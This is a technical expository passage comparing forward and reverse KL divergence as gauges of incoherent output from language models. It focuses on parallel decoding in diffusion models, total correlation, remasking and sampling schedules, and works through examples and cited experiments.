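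Real language models have a forward KL well above this level. If two models have perplexities of 20 and 20.5 on the same text, their forward KL differs by 25 nats over 1,024 tokens. Forward KL can't be negative, so the worse model's must be at least 25 nats. At that value, the formula would allow practically everything the model writes to be nonsense. Models with an even larger forward KL write mostly coherent text, so much of their forward KL must come from milder errors, such as slightly wrong odds between two reasonable words.

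An experiment by Chen and colleagues supports this reading. They trained models on a graph-reasoning task with problems of different lengths, where they could compute P exactly. Forward KL at the end of training grew in proportion to problem length. But the share of correct responses to which the models gave far too little probability did not grow, and the models could still find right answers when given repeated attempts. A large forward KL over a long text therefore doesn't show whether a generator is incoherent.

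### The same nonsense in both directions

The table compares the two divergences when real writers produce the bad texts with a total probability of 10^−8. It assumes the generator is otherwise perfect, so each divergence takes its lowest possible value. The last two columns divide the divergences by 1,024 to give values per token.

| Share of bad output | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Forward KL per token | Reverse KL per token |
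|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 8.5 | 0.0007 | 0.008 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 18.2 | 0.0045 | 0.018 |

Reverse KL is 4 to 13 times as large, but averaging over tokens makes it small too. At 0.018 nats per token, a generator that writes almost nothing but nonsense would still look close to perfect. Avoiding this problem requires measuring the total KL for a whole text or counting bad texts directly.

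The two directions differ more sharply in how they respond to severity. Suppose the bad texts are far worse, so that real writers produce them with probability 10^−100 instead of 10^−8. For a generator whose output is half bad, reverse KL rises from 8.5 to 114 nats. Forward KL stays at 0.69, so a single wrong digit and a page of random characters raise it by the same amount if the generator produces them equally often.

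Zhang and colleagues describe forward KL as "largely insensitive" to texts that are rare or absent in the target. This is true of how bad such texts are, but only partly true of how often the model produces them. A small forward KL for whole texts guarantees that nonsense is rare. A small forward KL per token guarantees this only if it is much smaller than one divided by the text's length in tokens.

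Reverse KL gives a guarantee that gets stronger as the bad texts get worse. Swapping the two distributions in an inequality from Gerchinovitz and colleagues gives

$$a \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln 2}{\ln(1/\delta)}$$

With a reverse KL of 1 nat, at most 9% of the model's output can fall in a set of texts that has probability 10^−8 under the real distribution, and at most 0.7% can fall in a set with probability 10^−100. A forward KL of 1 nat allows 63% in both cases. Both limits are useful only if the total KL for the whole text is small. A reverse KL of 25 nats allows all of the output to fall in a set with probability 10^−8.

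Using this inequality requires the value of reverse KL, which includes the hard-to-measure entropy of the generator. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound that avoids the entropy by using the reverse cross-entropy, which is the average surprise of generated text under P:

$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}\big[P(x)\le\varepsilon\big] \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[-\ln P(x)\big]}{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$$

Every text with a probability of at most ε has a surprise of at least ln(1/ε). If such texts make up a share a of the output, the average surprise is at least a·ln(1/ε), because the other texts can't have negative surprise.

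This bound is easier to apply because it needs only samples and a way to compute P(x), but it is much weaker for long texts. The reverse cross-entropy includes the generator's entropy, so it is large even for a perfect generator. At a perplexity of 20, it is 3,068 nats for a text of 1,024 tokens. With ε = 10^−8, the right-hand side is 167, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. Reducing ε until only texts with at least twice the average surprisal count as incoherent lowers the bound to 50%, although a perfect generator would almost never write such a text.

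The bound can be informative for short blocks. For example, if the average surprise of a block is 4 nats, at most 22% of blocks can have a probability of 10^−8 or less. Zhang and colleagues note that a small reverse KL implies a low incoherence rate only if entropy is also limited.

### Uses that tolerate nonsense

Theis and colleagues defend forward KL even though it barely changes when 99% of a model's samples are noise. Some applications never draw samples from the model, and for these the noise hardly matters.

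Lossless compression shows this most clearly. A compression program can use a model's probabilities to give common texts short codes, which makes the average code length essentially the model's average surprise. Replacing 99% of the model's output texts with noise adds 4.6 nats, or 6.6 bits, to each compressed file. That is less than one byte, while a 1,024-token text with a perplexity of 20 compresses to about 550 bytes. Forward KL also ignores how incoherent the noise is, because the program never has to encode a text that nobody writes.

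Prediction from a given input is similarly robust. Suppose the mixture has to label an image or fill in missing pixels. Its prediction is a weighted average of the good model's and the noise model's, and the weight on the good model is

$$\alpha = \sigma\big(\ln p(x) - \ln q(x) - \ln 99\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. A real image is vastly more probable under the good model than under noise, so α is almost exactly 1. The same applies to a language model that answers prompts. With the random-token noise described above, a real prompt of 20 tokens leaves the noise a weight of about 10^−66. A mixture that writes gibberish 99% of the time when it starts from nothing would answer that prompt as well as the good model alone.

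This defence applies to noise that a real input rules out, but not to the model that makes a fatal slip with probability 0.001 at every token, because no prompt makes the slips less likely. That model would compress text almost perfectly, using 1.5 extra bits per file, but 64% of its 1,024-token answers would contain a fatal slip. Such slips matter more than the noise mixture because most uses of language models involve long answers.

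Even then, forward KL is informative if there is a way to tell good answers from bad ones. Chen and colleagues analyse best-of-N sampling, in which a model answers N times and a reward function picks the best answer. They show that success depends on the coverage profile, which is the share of real answers at least N times as probable in the data as under the model. In the noise mixture, every real answer is 100 times as probable in the data, so the profile is zero for any N above 100. A few hundred attempts are therefore enough. Even without a prompt, 460 samples have a 99% chance of including at least one good text.

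If the slipping model makes three attempts at a 1,024-token answer, at least one is free of slips about 74% of the time. At ten times the length, only about one answer in 28,000 is free of slips, so finding one takes far more attempts.

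## Correct marginals, wrong sequences

A sampler that fills in several tokens at once can produce nonsense even if the network's prediction for every token is exactly right. Suppose real writers fill two blanks with "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half. A perfect network gives "New" and "Los" a probability of 0.5 each in the first blank, and "York" and "Angeles" 0.5 each in the second. If the sampler fills both blanks in one step, it draws the two words independently. Each of the four possible pairs then appears a quarter of the time, so half of the output is "New Angeles" or "Los York".

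Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues (2026) use this example in *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?* to explain what parallel decoding loses. Each real answer is twice as likely under P as under Q, so forward KL is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Reverse KL is infinite because the sampler generates pairs that real writers never produce.

### Total correlation and its reverse

The 0.69 nats measure how strongly the two words depend on each other. In general, the forward KL from a joint distribution P to the product of its marginals P₁, P₂ and so on is the total correlation, which *Serial Depth of Adaptive Parallel Sampling* (2026) traces to a 1960 paper by Watanabe. Reverse total correlation makes the same comparison but averages over the product of marginals:

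$$\mathrm{KL}\Big(P\,\Big\|\,\prod_i P_i\Big) = \sum_i H(P_i) - H(P)$$

$$\mathrm{KL}\Big(\prod_i P_i\,\Big\|\,P\Big) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\prod_i P_i}\big[-\ln P(x)\big] - \sum_i H(P_i)$$

Both are zero if the tokens are independent and positive otherwise. For two variables, the first is the mutual information. Palomar and Verdú named the second "lautum information", which is "mutual" spelled backwards. *Umlaut information* (2025) points out that lautum information, unlike mutual information, is not a combination of entropies. Lautum information depends on the exact probability under P of every combination that independent drawing can produce, including those that P almost never produces. If any of these combinations has zero probability under P, lautum information is infinite.

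### Why better predictions don't help

A real network's predictions, q₁, q₂ and so on, differ somewhat from the true marginals. Webb, Shidani and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Confidence in Diffusion*, separate this error from the one that independent drawing causes. Multiplying and dividing by the true marginals inside the log ratio, then averaging over P, gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\Big(P\,\Big\|\,\prod_i q_i\Big) = \mathrm{KL}\Big(P\,\Big\|\,\prod_i P_i\Big) + \sum_i \mathrm{KL}(P_i\,\|\,q_i)$$

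Training can reduce only the last sum, so forward KL is lowest when the marginals are exact. It then equals the total correlation. In the city example, the one-step sampler with the lowest possible forward KL therefore produces nonsense half the time.

A sampler with less accurate marginals can produce fewer nonsense pairs. If it gives "New" and "York" a probability of 0.9 each, only 18% of its pairs are nonsense, but forward KL rises to 1.71 nats. If it always writes "New York", it produces no nonsense and reverse KL falls to 0.69 nats, but forward KL becomes infinite.

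Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*, judge parallel decoding by reverse KL because it rewards a sampler for settling on one coherent answer. Their method replaces the mask at each open position with a blend of the mask and the most likely tokens there, so the network can take account of the candidates at other positions before the sampler commits to any. In one example, where the prompt allows "Harry Potter" or "Star Wars", the blended inputs changed the most likely output from "Harry Wars" under ordinary parallel decoding to "Harry Potter". The method also lowered reverse KL to a reference distribution, which they computed by having the same network fill in one token at a time and averaging over all orders.

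Independent drawing alone doesn't explain the "Harry Wars" example. If there were only two possible answers and "Harry Potter" had probability p, exact marginals would give "Harry Wars" a probability of p(1−p). This never exceeds the probability of drawing the likelier answer, which is the larger of p² and (1−p)². For "Harry Wars" to rank first, the network's predictions for the two words must also have been inconsistent with each other.

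Favouring the most likely tokens can make errors more common. *ParallelBench* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025) includes a task in which the model has to copy a list but replace one randomly chosen item with F. In a list of ten, each position keeps its item with probability 0.9. A sampler that writes the whole list at once and takes the most likely token at every position therefore copies the list unchanged and always fails, while drawing each token independently from its exact marginal succeeds 39% of the time. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned the diffusion model LLaDA 1.5 on this task. When it wrote the list in one step, it always failed with the most likely tokens and succeeded about 37% of the time with random draws, which is the theoretical rate for long lists.

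All valid outputs of this task are equally likely under P, and the sampler produces each of them equally often. The sampler's valid outputs therefore have the same distribution as P, and forward KL is −ln(1−a), the lowest value possible when a share a of the output is nonsense. The share of valid outputs, 1−a, is then exp(−total correlation). The same holds for every task in this table.

| Task | Total correlation (nats) | Valid outputs |
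|---|---|---|
| City name, both words at once | 0.69 | 50% |
| List of 10 with one item replaced, in one step | 0.95 | 39% |
| Ten commands, exactly two of them "add", in one step | 1.20 | 30% |
| Random shuffle of 10 items, two per step | 1.40, summed over steps | 25% |
| Random shuffle of 10 items, in one step | 7.92 | 0.04% |

Webb and colleagues tested the third task with a trained network. In two experiments where the network generated all ten commands at once, 70.3% and 70.7% of the command blocks had the wrong number of "add" commands, close to the predicted 69.8%.

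The marginals don't determine which tokens a sampler can safely write together. If "New Angeles" and "Los York" were also real cities and all four names were equally common, the correct prediction for each word would still be 50:50, but drawing the words independently would then give the correct distribution over names. Webb and colleagues prove that this ambiguity exists for any two positions where the network is uncertain. Many samplers still choose which tokens to write together based on the network's confidence in each one.

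High confidence limits the sampler's error. Asadov and colleagues, who also estimate total correlation in real language models, note that total correlation can't exceed the sum of the tokens' entropies minus the largest of them. But this limit can still allow frequent errors. Suppose the network predicts 0 with 90% confidence at each of four binary positions. If the four digits are independent, the sampler makes no error. If they always agree, so that the real texts are 0000 and 1111, total correlation is 0.98 nats and 34% of the sampler's outputs contain both digits.

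### Opposite rankings

Forward and reverse KL can give different rankings of which kind of dependence is worse to ignore. In the table, each sampler draws two binary digits independently from their exact marginals.

| Distribution | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare clash, real | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | | |
| Rare clash, sampled | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.011 | infinite |
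| Usual agreement, real | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | | |
| Usual agreement, sampled | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

In the first case, drawing the digits independently barely changes how often the common pairs appear, but it produces an impossible pair 1% of the time. In the second, it removes the digits' strong tendency to agree, but every pair it produces also occurs in real data. Forward KL is 33 times as high in the second case, but reverse KL is infinite only in the first.

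The ranking by reverse KL depends on the clash being impossible. If the pair 11 has a real probability of 10^−8, reverse KL in the first case is 0.13 nats, less than the 0.51 nats in the second. It exceeds 0.51 nats only when that probability falls below about 3 × 10^−25. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with a similar pair of distributions. They replace zero probabilities with a small constant to keep the computation stable, so the finite reverse KL they report for the impossible pair depends on that constant.

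### Errors across blocks

Most samplers write a text in several blocks. Let b_m be the tokens in block m and b_{<m} those in the earlier blocks. A sampler with exact marginals draws each token in b_m independently, using its true probability given b_{<m}. The chain rule works for blocks as it does for single tokens, so the log ratio for a whole text is

$$\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} = \sum_m \ln\frac{P(b_m\mid b_{<m})}{\prod_{i\in m} P(x_i\mid b_{<m})}$$

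Averaging this over real texts gives forward KL. With the earlier blocks held fixed, the average of each term is the total correlation of the next block. Turning the ratio upside down and averaging over generated texts gives the reverse version, so Zhang and colleagues arrive at

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_m \mathbb{E}_{b_{<m}\sim P}\big[\text{total correlation of } b_m \text{ given } b_{<m}\big]$$

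$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_m \mathbb{E}_{b_{<m}\sim Q}\big[\text{reverse total correlation of } b_m \text{ given } b_{<m}\big]$$

The first average uses prefixes from real text and the second uses prefixes that the sampler generated, as in the token-by-token formulas for autoregressive models. When every prediction is exact, the token-by-token sums are zero, but the block sums are zero only if the tokens within each block are independent given the earlier blocks. The block formulas assume that the blocks are fixed in advance. If the sampler generates a block that has zero probability under P, then P doesn't define probabilities for what follows, but reverse KL is already infinite.

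### The Block-HMM experiment

Zhang and colleagues measured both divergences on artificial texts from what they call a Block-HMM, a hidden Markov model that produces whole blocks. Each text has 64 binary digits in eight blocks of eight. Each block has a hidden state, which stays the same from one block to the next 90% of the time. Seven content digits in the block are each 1 with probability 0.9 in one state and 0.1 in the other. The eighth digit makes the number of 1s in the block even, but with a small probability η it takes the wrong value.

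The parallel sampler generates one eight-digit block per step, drawing each digit independently from its exact marginal given the earlier blocks. The experiment uses no trained network, so every error comes from the sampling method. As a control, a second sampler lists all 256 possible blocks and draws one according to their exact probabilities.

At η = 10^−8, the parallel sampler's reverse KL was more than 70 nats, and about half of its blocks broke the parity rule. Its forward KL stayed between roughly 11 and 13 nats as η rose from 10^−8 to 10^−4. The control had a reverse KL of zero.

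These numbers are easy to reconstruct. Taken alone, the parity digit is close to a fair coin, so the sampler gets it wrong about half the time. Given the content digits, P gives the right value a probability of 1−η and the wrong value η. The parity rule therefore adds about this much to the reverse KL of each block:

$$\frac12\ln\frac{1/2}{1-\eta}+\frac12\ln\frac{1/2}{\eta}\;\approx\;\frac12\ln\frac1\eta-\ln 2$$

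Over eight blocks, that comes to 68 nats at η = 10^−8. The content digits add a few more because they share a hidden state, bringing the total to a little over 70.

The parity rule adds about ln 2 nats per block to forward KL at every level of noise, because real blocks almost always have the right digit and the sampler gives that digit a probability of about one half. This adds up to 5.5 nats for the whole text. The shared hidden state adds nearly 7 more, so more than half of the forward KL in this experiment is unrelated to parity.

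| Parity noise η | Forward KL from parity | Reverse KL from parity | Blocks that break parity | First blocks below the 10^−8 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−8 | 5.5 | 68 | about 50% | 50% |
| 10^−7 | 5.5 | 59 | about 50% | 49% |
| 10^−6 | 5.5 | 50 | about 50% | 44% |
| 10^−5 | 5.5 | 41 | about 50% | 27% |
| 10^−4 | 5.5 | 31 | about 50% | 0% |

A forward KL of 12 nats is large for such short texts, though Zhang and colleagues describe it as modest. The real texts have an entropy of only about 21 nats, so the sampler's perplexity per digit is about 1.7, compared with an ideal of 1.4 and 2 for pure guessing. An ordinary evaluation would reveal this gap. By the formula in the previous section, a forward KL of 12 nats also allows practically all of the output to be nonsense, and only about one in 256 of the sampler's texts obeys the parity rule in all eight blocks.

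Forward KL stays flat as η changes because the sampler breaks the rule equally often at every setting. The experiment therefore confirms that forward KL doesn't depend on how implausible an error is, but it doesn't show that forward KL can be small when errors are frequent. The rare clash in the previous table comes closer, with a forward KL of 0.011 nats and 1% of the output impossible.

The paper's incoherence rate falls as η rises because of the fixed threshold discussed in the previous section, though Zhang and colleagues remark that the rate closely tracks reverse KL. The last column of the table applies this threshold to the first block.

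### The cost of exact verification

A verifier can remove the sampling error by rejecting some of the sampler's drafts. Let R(x) be the probability that independent drawing produces a block x, and let M be the largest value of P(x)/R(x). If the verifier accepts each draft with probability P(x)/(M·R(x)), the accepted drafts follow P exactly. The overall probability of acceptance is 1/M, so each accepted block takes M drafts on average.

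The total correlation is the average of ln(P(x)/R(x)) over real blocks, and ln M is its largest value. A maximum is never below an average, so

$$\text{expected number of drafts} \;\ge\; M \;\ge\; e^{\text{total correlation}}$$

In the city example, both real names have a ratio of 2. The verifier accepts every real name and rejects every false one, so getting an accepted name takes two drafts on average, which equals the exponential of ln 2.

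The proof by Zhang and colleagues assumes that the verifier applies the same acceptance rule to every draft. *On Channel Simulation with Causal Rejection Samplers* (2024) gives a short argument that also covers rules that change from one draft to the next. The final draft must be x with probability P(x), and this probability can't exceed the expected number of drafts equal to x. That number is R(x) times the expected total number of drafts, so the expected total is at least P(x)/R(x) for every x, and therefore at least M.

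M can be far larger than the exponential of the total correlation. Suppose the earlier blocks of a Block-HMM text make it almost certain that the hidden state favours 1s. The next block then has a total correlation of about 1.4 nats, whose exponential is only about four drafts. But the state switches 10% of the time, so about 5% of real blocks are all 0s. Independent drawing produces that block about once in 400,000 drafts, so exact verification needs nearly 19,000 drafts on average. Listing all 256 possible blocks, as the control sampler did, takes much less computation.

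The number of drafts needed also depends on how often the verifier checks the text. A text with ten independent city names takes an average of 20 drafts if the verifier checks each name separately, and 2^10, or 1,024, if it accepts or rejects the text as a whole.

These bounds apply only to methods that must output one of the drafts. Speculative decoding uses a larger model to check tokens drafted by a faster one. It keeps the tokens before the first rejection and draws a new token to replace the rejected one. This preserves the larger model's distribution without waiting for a draft with no rejected tokens, but it requires a model that supplies the correct probability of each token given those before it.

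### Why remasking gives no guarantee

Diffusion samplers often try to correct errors by masking some finished tokens and drawing them again. If a sampler has written "New Angeles" and masks only the second word, a perfect network predicts "York" with certainty. But if it masks both words and draws them in the same step, the new pair is wrong half the time. A sampler that redraws both words whenever they don't match, up to ten times, leaves a mismatched pair in one text out of 2,048. That may be good enough in practice, but reverse KL is still infinite.

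Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that each round of remasking has a nonzero chance of writing an impossible combination, whatever the text looked like before. This includes the last round, so reverse KL is infinite after any finite number of rounds. The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, and the proof gives no estimate of how often the errors occur.

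Some remasking rules don't satisfy the assumption. In the Block-HMM, for example, a sampler could draw each block in parallel and then redraw only its parity digit, using the exact probabilities given the other seven digits. The share of blocks that break the parity rule would fall from about one half to η. Reverse KL would fall only to roughly 4 nats, because the sampler would still draw the content digits without accounting for their shared hidden state.

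This repair works because the other seven digits are always a possible start to a block. Webb and colleagues show that it can fail when the surrounding tokens are also an impossible combination. In the language whose only texts are 0000 and 1111, a parallel sampler writes a text with one odd digit, such as 0001, half the time. Given the three 0s, a perfect network assigns the final 1 a probability of zero, so a sampler that remasks unlikely tokens can find and correct it. But in six of the 16 equally likely outputs, the sampler writes two of each digit, as in 0011. Whichever digit it masks, the other three still contain both a 0 and a 1, so P doesn't define a distribution for the missing digit, and the sampler could remask any of them.

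Remasking can also leave valid texts in the wrong proportions. A sampler that changes one word at a time can't turn "New York" into "Los Angeles" without passing through a false name. If it changes both words at once, it again draws them independently, even though they depend on each other. So if a sampler writes "New York" too often, remasking may remove the false names without making "New York" less frequent.

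Webb and colleagues looked for such distortions in a small trained model. Each text in their task has nine random digits, ten commands and an answer. Eight of the commands move a pointer along the digits, two add the digit under the pointer to a total, and the answer is that total. With one choice of settings, a sampler that used confidence to decide what to write and remask produced 2,000 texts that were all different and all had the right answer. Yet their overall token frequencies differed from those in the training data by 29 times as much as sampling noise would explain.

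The same network matched the training frequencies to within sampling noise when Webb and colleagues fixed the writing order by hand. It wrote the nine independent digits together, then the commands one at a time, and the answer last. Between 98.7% and 99.6% of these texts had the right answer. The comparison shows that a set of valid texts can still have the wrong distribution, but it doesn't isolate the effect of remasking, because the confidence rule also determined the first draft.

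Revising finished tokens can produce an exact distribution in very few steps if the predictor is designed for the purpose. In *Diffusion Language Models are Provably Optimal Parallel Samplers*, Jiang, Haghtalab and Chen (2025) construct a sampler for binary strings with an even number of 1s that needs two steps, whatever the length. The first step writes a draft of random digits that always ends with 0, for example 1100. The second keeps the first digit and replaces each later one with 1 if it differs from the digit before it in the draft and 0 otherwise, which gives 1010. Every valid string is equally likely, and the second step can write all its digits at once because the draft determines them.

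Jiang and colleagues also construct an exact sampler that uses remasking and a fixed number of steps. They prove that without remasking or revision, no fixed number of steps is enough for strings of every length if the predictor is a logic circuit of limited depth, a common theoretical model of a transformer. These results are consistent with the failures above. In the two-step sampler, the first draft is scratch work that the predictor turns into a valid string by following a rule. Training only to predict missing tokens in real text doesn't reward a network for learning such a rule.

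## How many sampling steps are enough depends on the measure

A masked diffusion model saves time by generating several tokens per step, but how many it can safely generate at once depends on how errors are measured. For some languages, a fixed number of steps keeps perplexity close to the ideal at any text length, but almost every long text contains an error unless the number of steps grows with the length. Feng and colleagues proved a version of both statements. Their experiments show a similar difference between the two measures, although they score generated text, whereas the perplexity theorem concerns real text.

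### Two theorems with opposite answers

Feng and colleagues' first measure, the token error rate, is the perplexity of real text under the sampler's output distribution. Their second, the sequence error rate, is the share of generated texts that are impossible under P.

The first theorem concerns n-gram languages, in which each token depends only on the n−1 tokens before it. It assumes that the forward KL from the true distribution of each masked token to the network's prediction is less than e. For any small ε and long enough texts, some masking schedule then satisfies

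$$\ln(\text{token error rate}) \;\le\; \ln(\text{ideal}) + e + 4\varepsilon \ln V$$

with a number of steps of order (n−1)/εⁿ, where V is the vocabulary size. The text length L does not appear in the number of steps.

The proof relies on the short memory of these languages. Once n−1 consecutive tokens are known, the text to their left is independent of the text to their right. The first step fills in a small share of the positions at random, which creates many such runs of known tokens in a long text. Each later step adds so few tokens that two of them rarely fall between the same two runs. When they do, the sampler draws them as if they were independent, which adds at most ln V nats to the forward KL for each extra token. The share of tokens affected depends on ε and n, but not on L.

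The theorem describes how the number of steps scales, but its constants are too loose for practical use. With n = 2, eight possible tokens and ε = 0.1, the proof requires 2,161 steps and texts of almost 23,000 tokens, and still allows a perplexity 2.3 times the ideal.

The second theorem is that sampling from some hidden Markov model requires a number of steps proportional to the length of the text. The model's texts consist of independent blocks of five tokens. Within a block, every pair of tokens shares one coin toss, and each token encodes the results of its four tosses, so there are 16 possible tokens. A block is possible only if the two tokens in every pair encode the same result for their shared toss. If the sampler draws two tokens of a block in the same step, each gets its own toss, and the results differ half the time.

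However a schedule spreads the tokens over N steps, two given tokens fall in the same step with a probability of at least 1/N. A text has L/5 blocks, so

$$\text{sequence error rate} \;\ge\; 1-\Big(1-\frac{p}{N}\Big)^{L/5}$$

where p is the probability that two tokens drawn together disagree. It is 1/2 for a perfect network and at least 1/4 for the prediction errors that the theorem allows. With one step for every 24 tokens, at least 70% of long texts are impossible. The published proof also prints a constant that corresponds to one step for every 12 tokens, for which this formula gives only 45%, but the theorem holds with the smaller constant.

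### One language under both measures

The five-token blocks show why the theorems are consistent. Suppose the network is perfect and each token falls in one of N steps at random. A text has 2L pairs of tokens that share a toss. About 2L/N of these pairs fall in the same step, and half of those disagree, so a text has L/N disagreements on average. When N is large, the share of texts with no disagreements is about e^(−L/N).

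The sampler produces every possible text with the same fraction of its true probability, so forward KL is minus the logarithm of that share:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) \approx \frac{L}{N} \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{L}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) \approx \frac{1}{N}$$

The token error rate depends on the second quantity, which does not depend on L. With 100 steps, perplexity is 4.04 at any length, compared with an ideal of 4. But 63% of 100-token texts are impossible, as are more than 99.99% of 1,000-token texts. Keeping impossible texts to 1% would take 100 steps per token.

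That last figure is so high because a random schedule can put two tokens in the same step even when there are more steps than tokens. In this example, a sampler that writes exactly one token per step takes L steps and makes no errors, while one that writes exactly two per step gets about 37% of long texts right, whatever their length.

Increasing the number of steps in proportion to length doesn't always keep the error rate constant. In the shuffling task of Kang and colleagues, a sampler that writes two items per step produces a valid order 25% of the time for 10 items but only 8% for 100. Any two items could clash, so longer lists have more chances for error even when the sampler writes the same number of items per step.

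### What the experiments scored

Feng and colleagues trained masked diffusion and autoregressive models on three n-gram languages and a hidden Markov model, each with eight possible tokens. They generated 2,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens per setting, using between 8 and 2,048 steps. About 64 steps were enough for the diffusion models to come close to the autoregressive models' generative perplexity, and they generated text 1.57 times as fast. The sequence error rate fell much more slowly as the number of steps increased. Even with 2,048 steps, the diffusion models made errors, while the autoregressive models made none.

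Random schedules explain part of the remaining gap. If each token in a 512-token text is equally likely to fall in any of 2,048 steps, about 22% of texts still have two neighbouring tokens in the same step. The rest of the gap may come from errors in the trained network's predictions.

The first theorem concerns real text scored by the sampler. These experiments use the true distribution to score the sampler's text, so generative perplexity is a reverse measure. It differs from reverse KL because it leaves out the entropy of the output. Feng and colleagues checked that the trained models reached near-ideal perplexity on held-out text, but that check doesn't cover sampling with few steps.

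Feng and colleagues measured sequence errors and generative perplexity on different versions of each language, as their appendix explains. For sequence errors, they set small transition probabilities to zero, with cutoffs between 0.003 and 0.008, so that some sequences became impossible. For generative perplexity, they did not remove these transitions, because the measure had to stay well defined. Generative perplexity looked good while many sequences were wrong, which seems to suggest that a reverse measure can miss incoherence too, but the use of two versions complicates this reading.

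With pruning on, a single impossible sequence among the 2,000 would have made average surprise infinite, so the reverse measure would have detected the problem. If the transition that makes such a sequence impossible instead has a probability of 0.008 with pruning off, its surprise is 4.8 nats, and one such transition in 512 tokens raises generative perplexity by less than 1%. As in the Block-HMM experiment, the reverse measure depends on how improbable an error is under P, and averaging over tokens reduces the error's effect.

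Feng and colleagues also tested a diffusion model trained on web text. With 32 steps for 1,024 tokens, it matched GPT-2 medium's generative perplexity, as scored by GPT-2 large, and ran 2.28 times as fast. Its perplexity on real text could still be poor at 32 steps. Turok and colleagues calculated this measure exactly for another diffusion model and found that going from one token per step to eight raised it at least sixfold. Their samplers chose positions by fixed rules, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they show that forward KL can get much worse at step counts where generative perplexity looks good.

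On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, a diffusion model with 1.1 billion parameters lost accuracy sharply when it used fewer sampling steps than there were tokens in the sequence, and gained only slightly from using more. This fits the second theorem, since one wrong token can spoil a calculation. But accuracy isn't the same as sequence error, because a well-formed solution with a wrong answer might be quite probable in real writing.

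### The best schedule for forward KL

A sampling schedule sets the number of steps and how many tokens to write in each. Chen, Cong and Li (2025), in *Optimal inference schedules for masked diffusion models*, derive an exact formula for the error a schedule causes when the network is perfect and the sampler picks positions at random.

Their formula uses an information curve. Its value Z_j is the mutual information between a randomly chosen token and j−1 other randomly chosen tokens, averaged over all choices. The curve starts at zero and never falls, because seeing more tokens can't make the next one less predictable on average. If step i writes s_i tokens and N_{i−1} tokens are already in place, then

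$$\text{average forward KL} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{s_i}\big(Z_{N_{i-1}+j}-Z_{N_{i-1}+1}\big)$$

Within a step, the sampler draws each token after the first without using the tokens before it in that step. Each bracketed term is the information that one token misses as a result. On a graph, the total is the area between the information curve and a staircase that rises only at the start of each step.

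Two languages of four binary digits show how much the curve matters. If the only texts are 0000 and 1111, any digit reveals all the others, so the curve jumps from 0 to ln 2 at the second token. Writing one digit and then the other three at once samples this language exactly. If the language instead contains every text with an even number of 1s, a digit can't be predicted at all until the other three are known, so the jump comes at the last token. Writing three digits at once and then the fourth is exact for this language, but writing one and then three at once gives an impossible text half the time.

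The formula averages the forward KL over the possible choices of positions. A sampler that chooses new positions for each text has a lower forward KL than this average, because a text that is unlikely under one choice can be more likely under another. In the five-token block language, the average is about 1.39 L/N nats, compared with L/N for the sampler's output distribution.

In practice, nobody knows the information curve in advance. Chen and colleagues prove that no sampler can always find a good schedule quickly by querying the network. Their hard cases are codes in which any k symbols look completely random but together determine all the rest. Until a sampler has fixed k symbols, the network's predictions are the same as for random text, so querying it doesn't reveal where the information curve jumps. No single method can handle both random text and every such code in fewer steps than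 a constant fraction of the length.

They do find good schedules when total correlation is small. A sampler that knows an upper limit on the text's total correlation can bring the average forward KL down to ε in a number of steps of order

$$\frac{\text{total correlation}}{\varepsilon}\,\ln L$$

A similar result holds for dual total correlation, which is the area above the information curve instead of below it. This quantity is small when, for example, the language is a mixture of a few distributions, each with independent tokens.

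Because ε limits forward KL for the whole text, a small ε guarantees that few generated texts are impossible: at most 1% when ε is 0.01 nats. But when there are too few steps to reach such a small value, the schedule with the lowest forward KL may produce more nonsense than another schedule with the same number of steps.

Suppose a text has three tokens, each with a digit and a topic label. The digits are random except that the number of 1s is always even. Each text has one of ten topics, and each token shows the right label with probability 0.9 and otherwise one of the nine wrong labels at random. A sampler with two steps has these options:

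| Schedule | Average forward KL | Impossible texts |
|---|---|---|
| One token, then two | 0.91 | 50% |
| Two tokens, then one | 1.40 | 0% |

Writing one token first makes the other two more likely to match in topic, which lowers forward KL by more than breaking the digit rule raises it. But real text can have mismatched topics, while it never has an odd number of 1s, so minimising forward KL selects the schedule that produces nonsense half the time.

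Chen and colleagues suggest that users who don't know the total correlation try several guesses until the samples look coherent. The schedule comes from a forward measure, but users then decide when to stop by reading generated text.

### Trained models on tasks with and without dependence

Kang and colleagues built ParallelBench, a set of 17 tasks that are easy for people and differ in how strongly the output tokens depend on one another. Ten involve a waiting line of customers, five involve writing short texts, and two are puzzles. The main tests used the diffusion model LLaDA 1.5 with three to six names in the line.

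Writing several tokens per step affected accuracy differently on two nearly identical tasks. When the model had to replace a random customer, it was almost always right writing one token at a time, but accuracy fell quickly as it wrote more per step. When the instructions specified which customer to replace, it was right less than half the time, but writing in parallel made little difference. The second task has only one correct answer, so a perfect network would predict every token with certainty and total correlation would be zero. Fine-tuning raised one-at-a-time accuracy to nearly 100% on both tasks, but it eliminated the drop in accuracy from parallel decoding only on the second.

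In writing tasks, grammar was nearly perfect with one token per step and deteriorated with more, especially when the model had to combine unrelated words such as "algorithm", "river", "symphony" and "moss" in a sentence. But on summaries and paraphrases, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, which compare generated text with a reference text or the original sentence, fell only slightly. An ungrammatical sentence can still contain most of the right words and so get a high similarity score.

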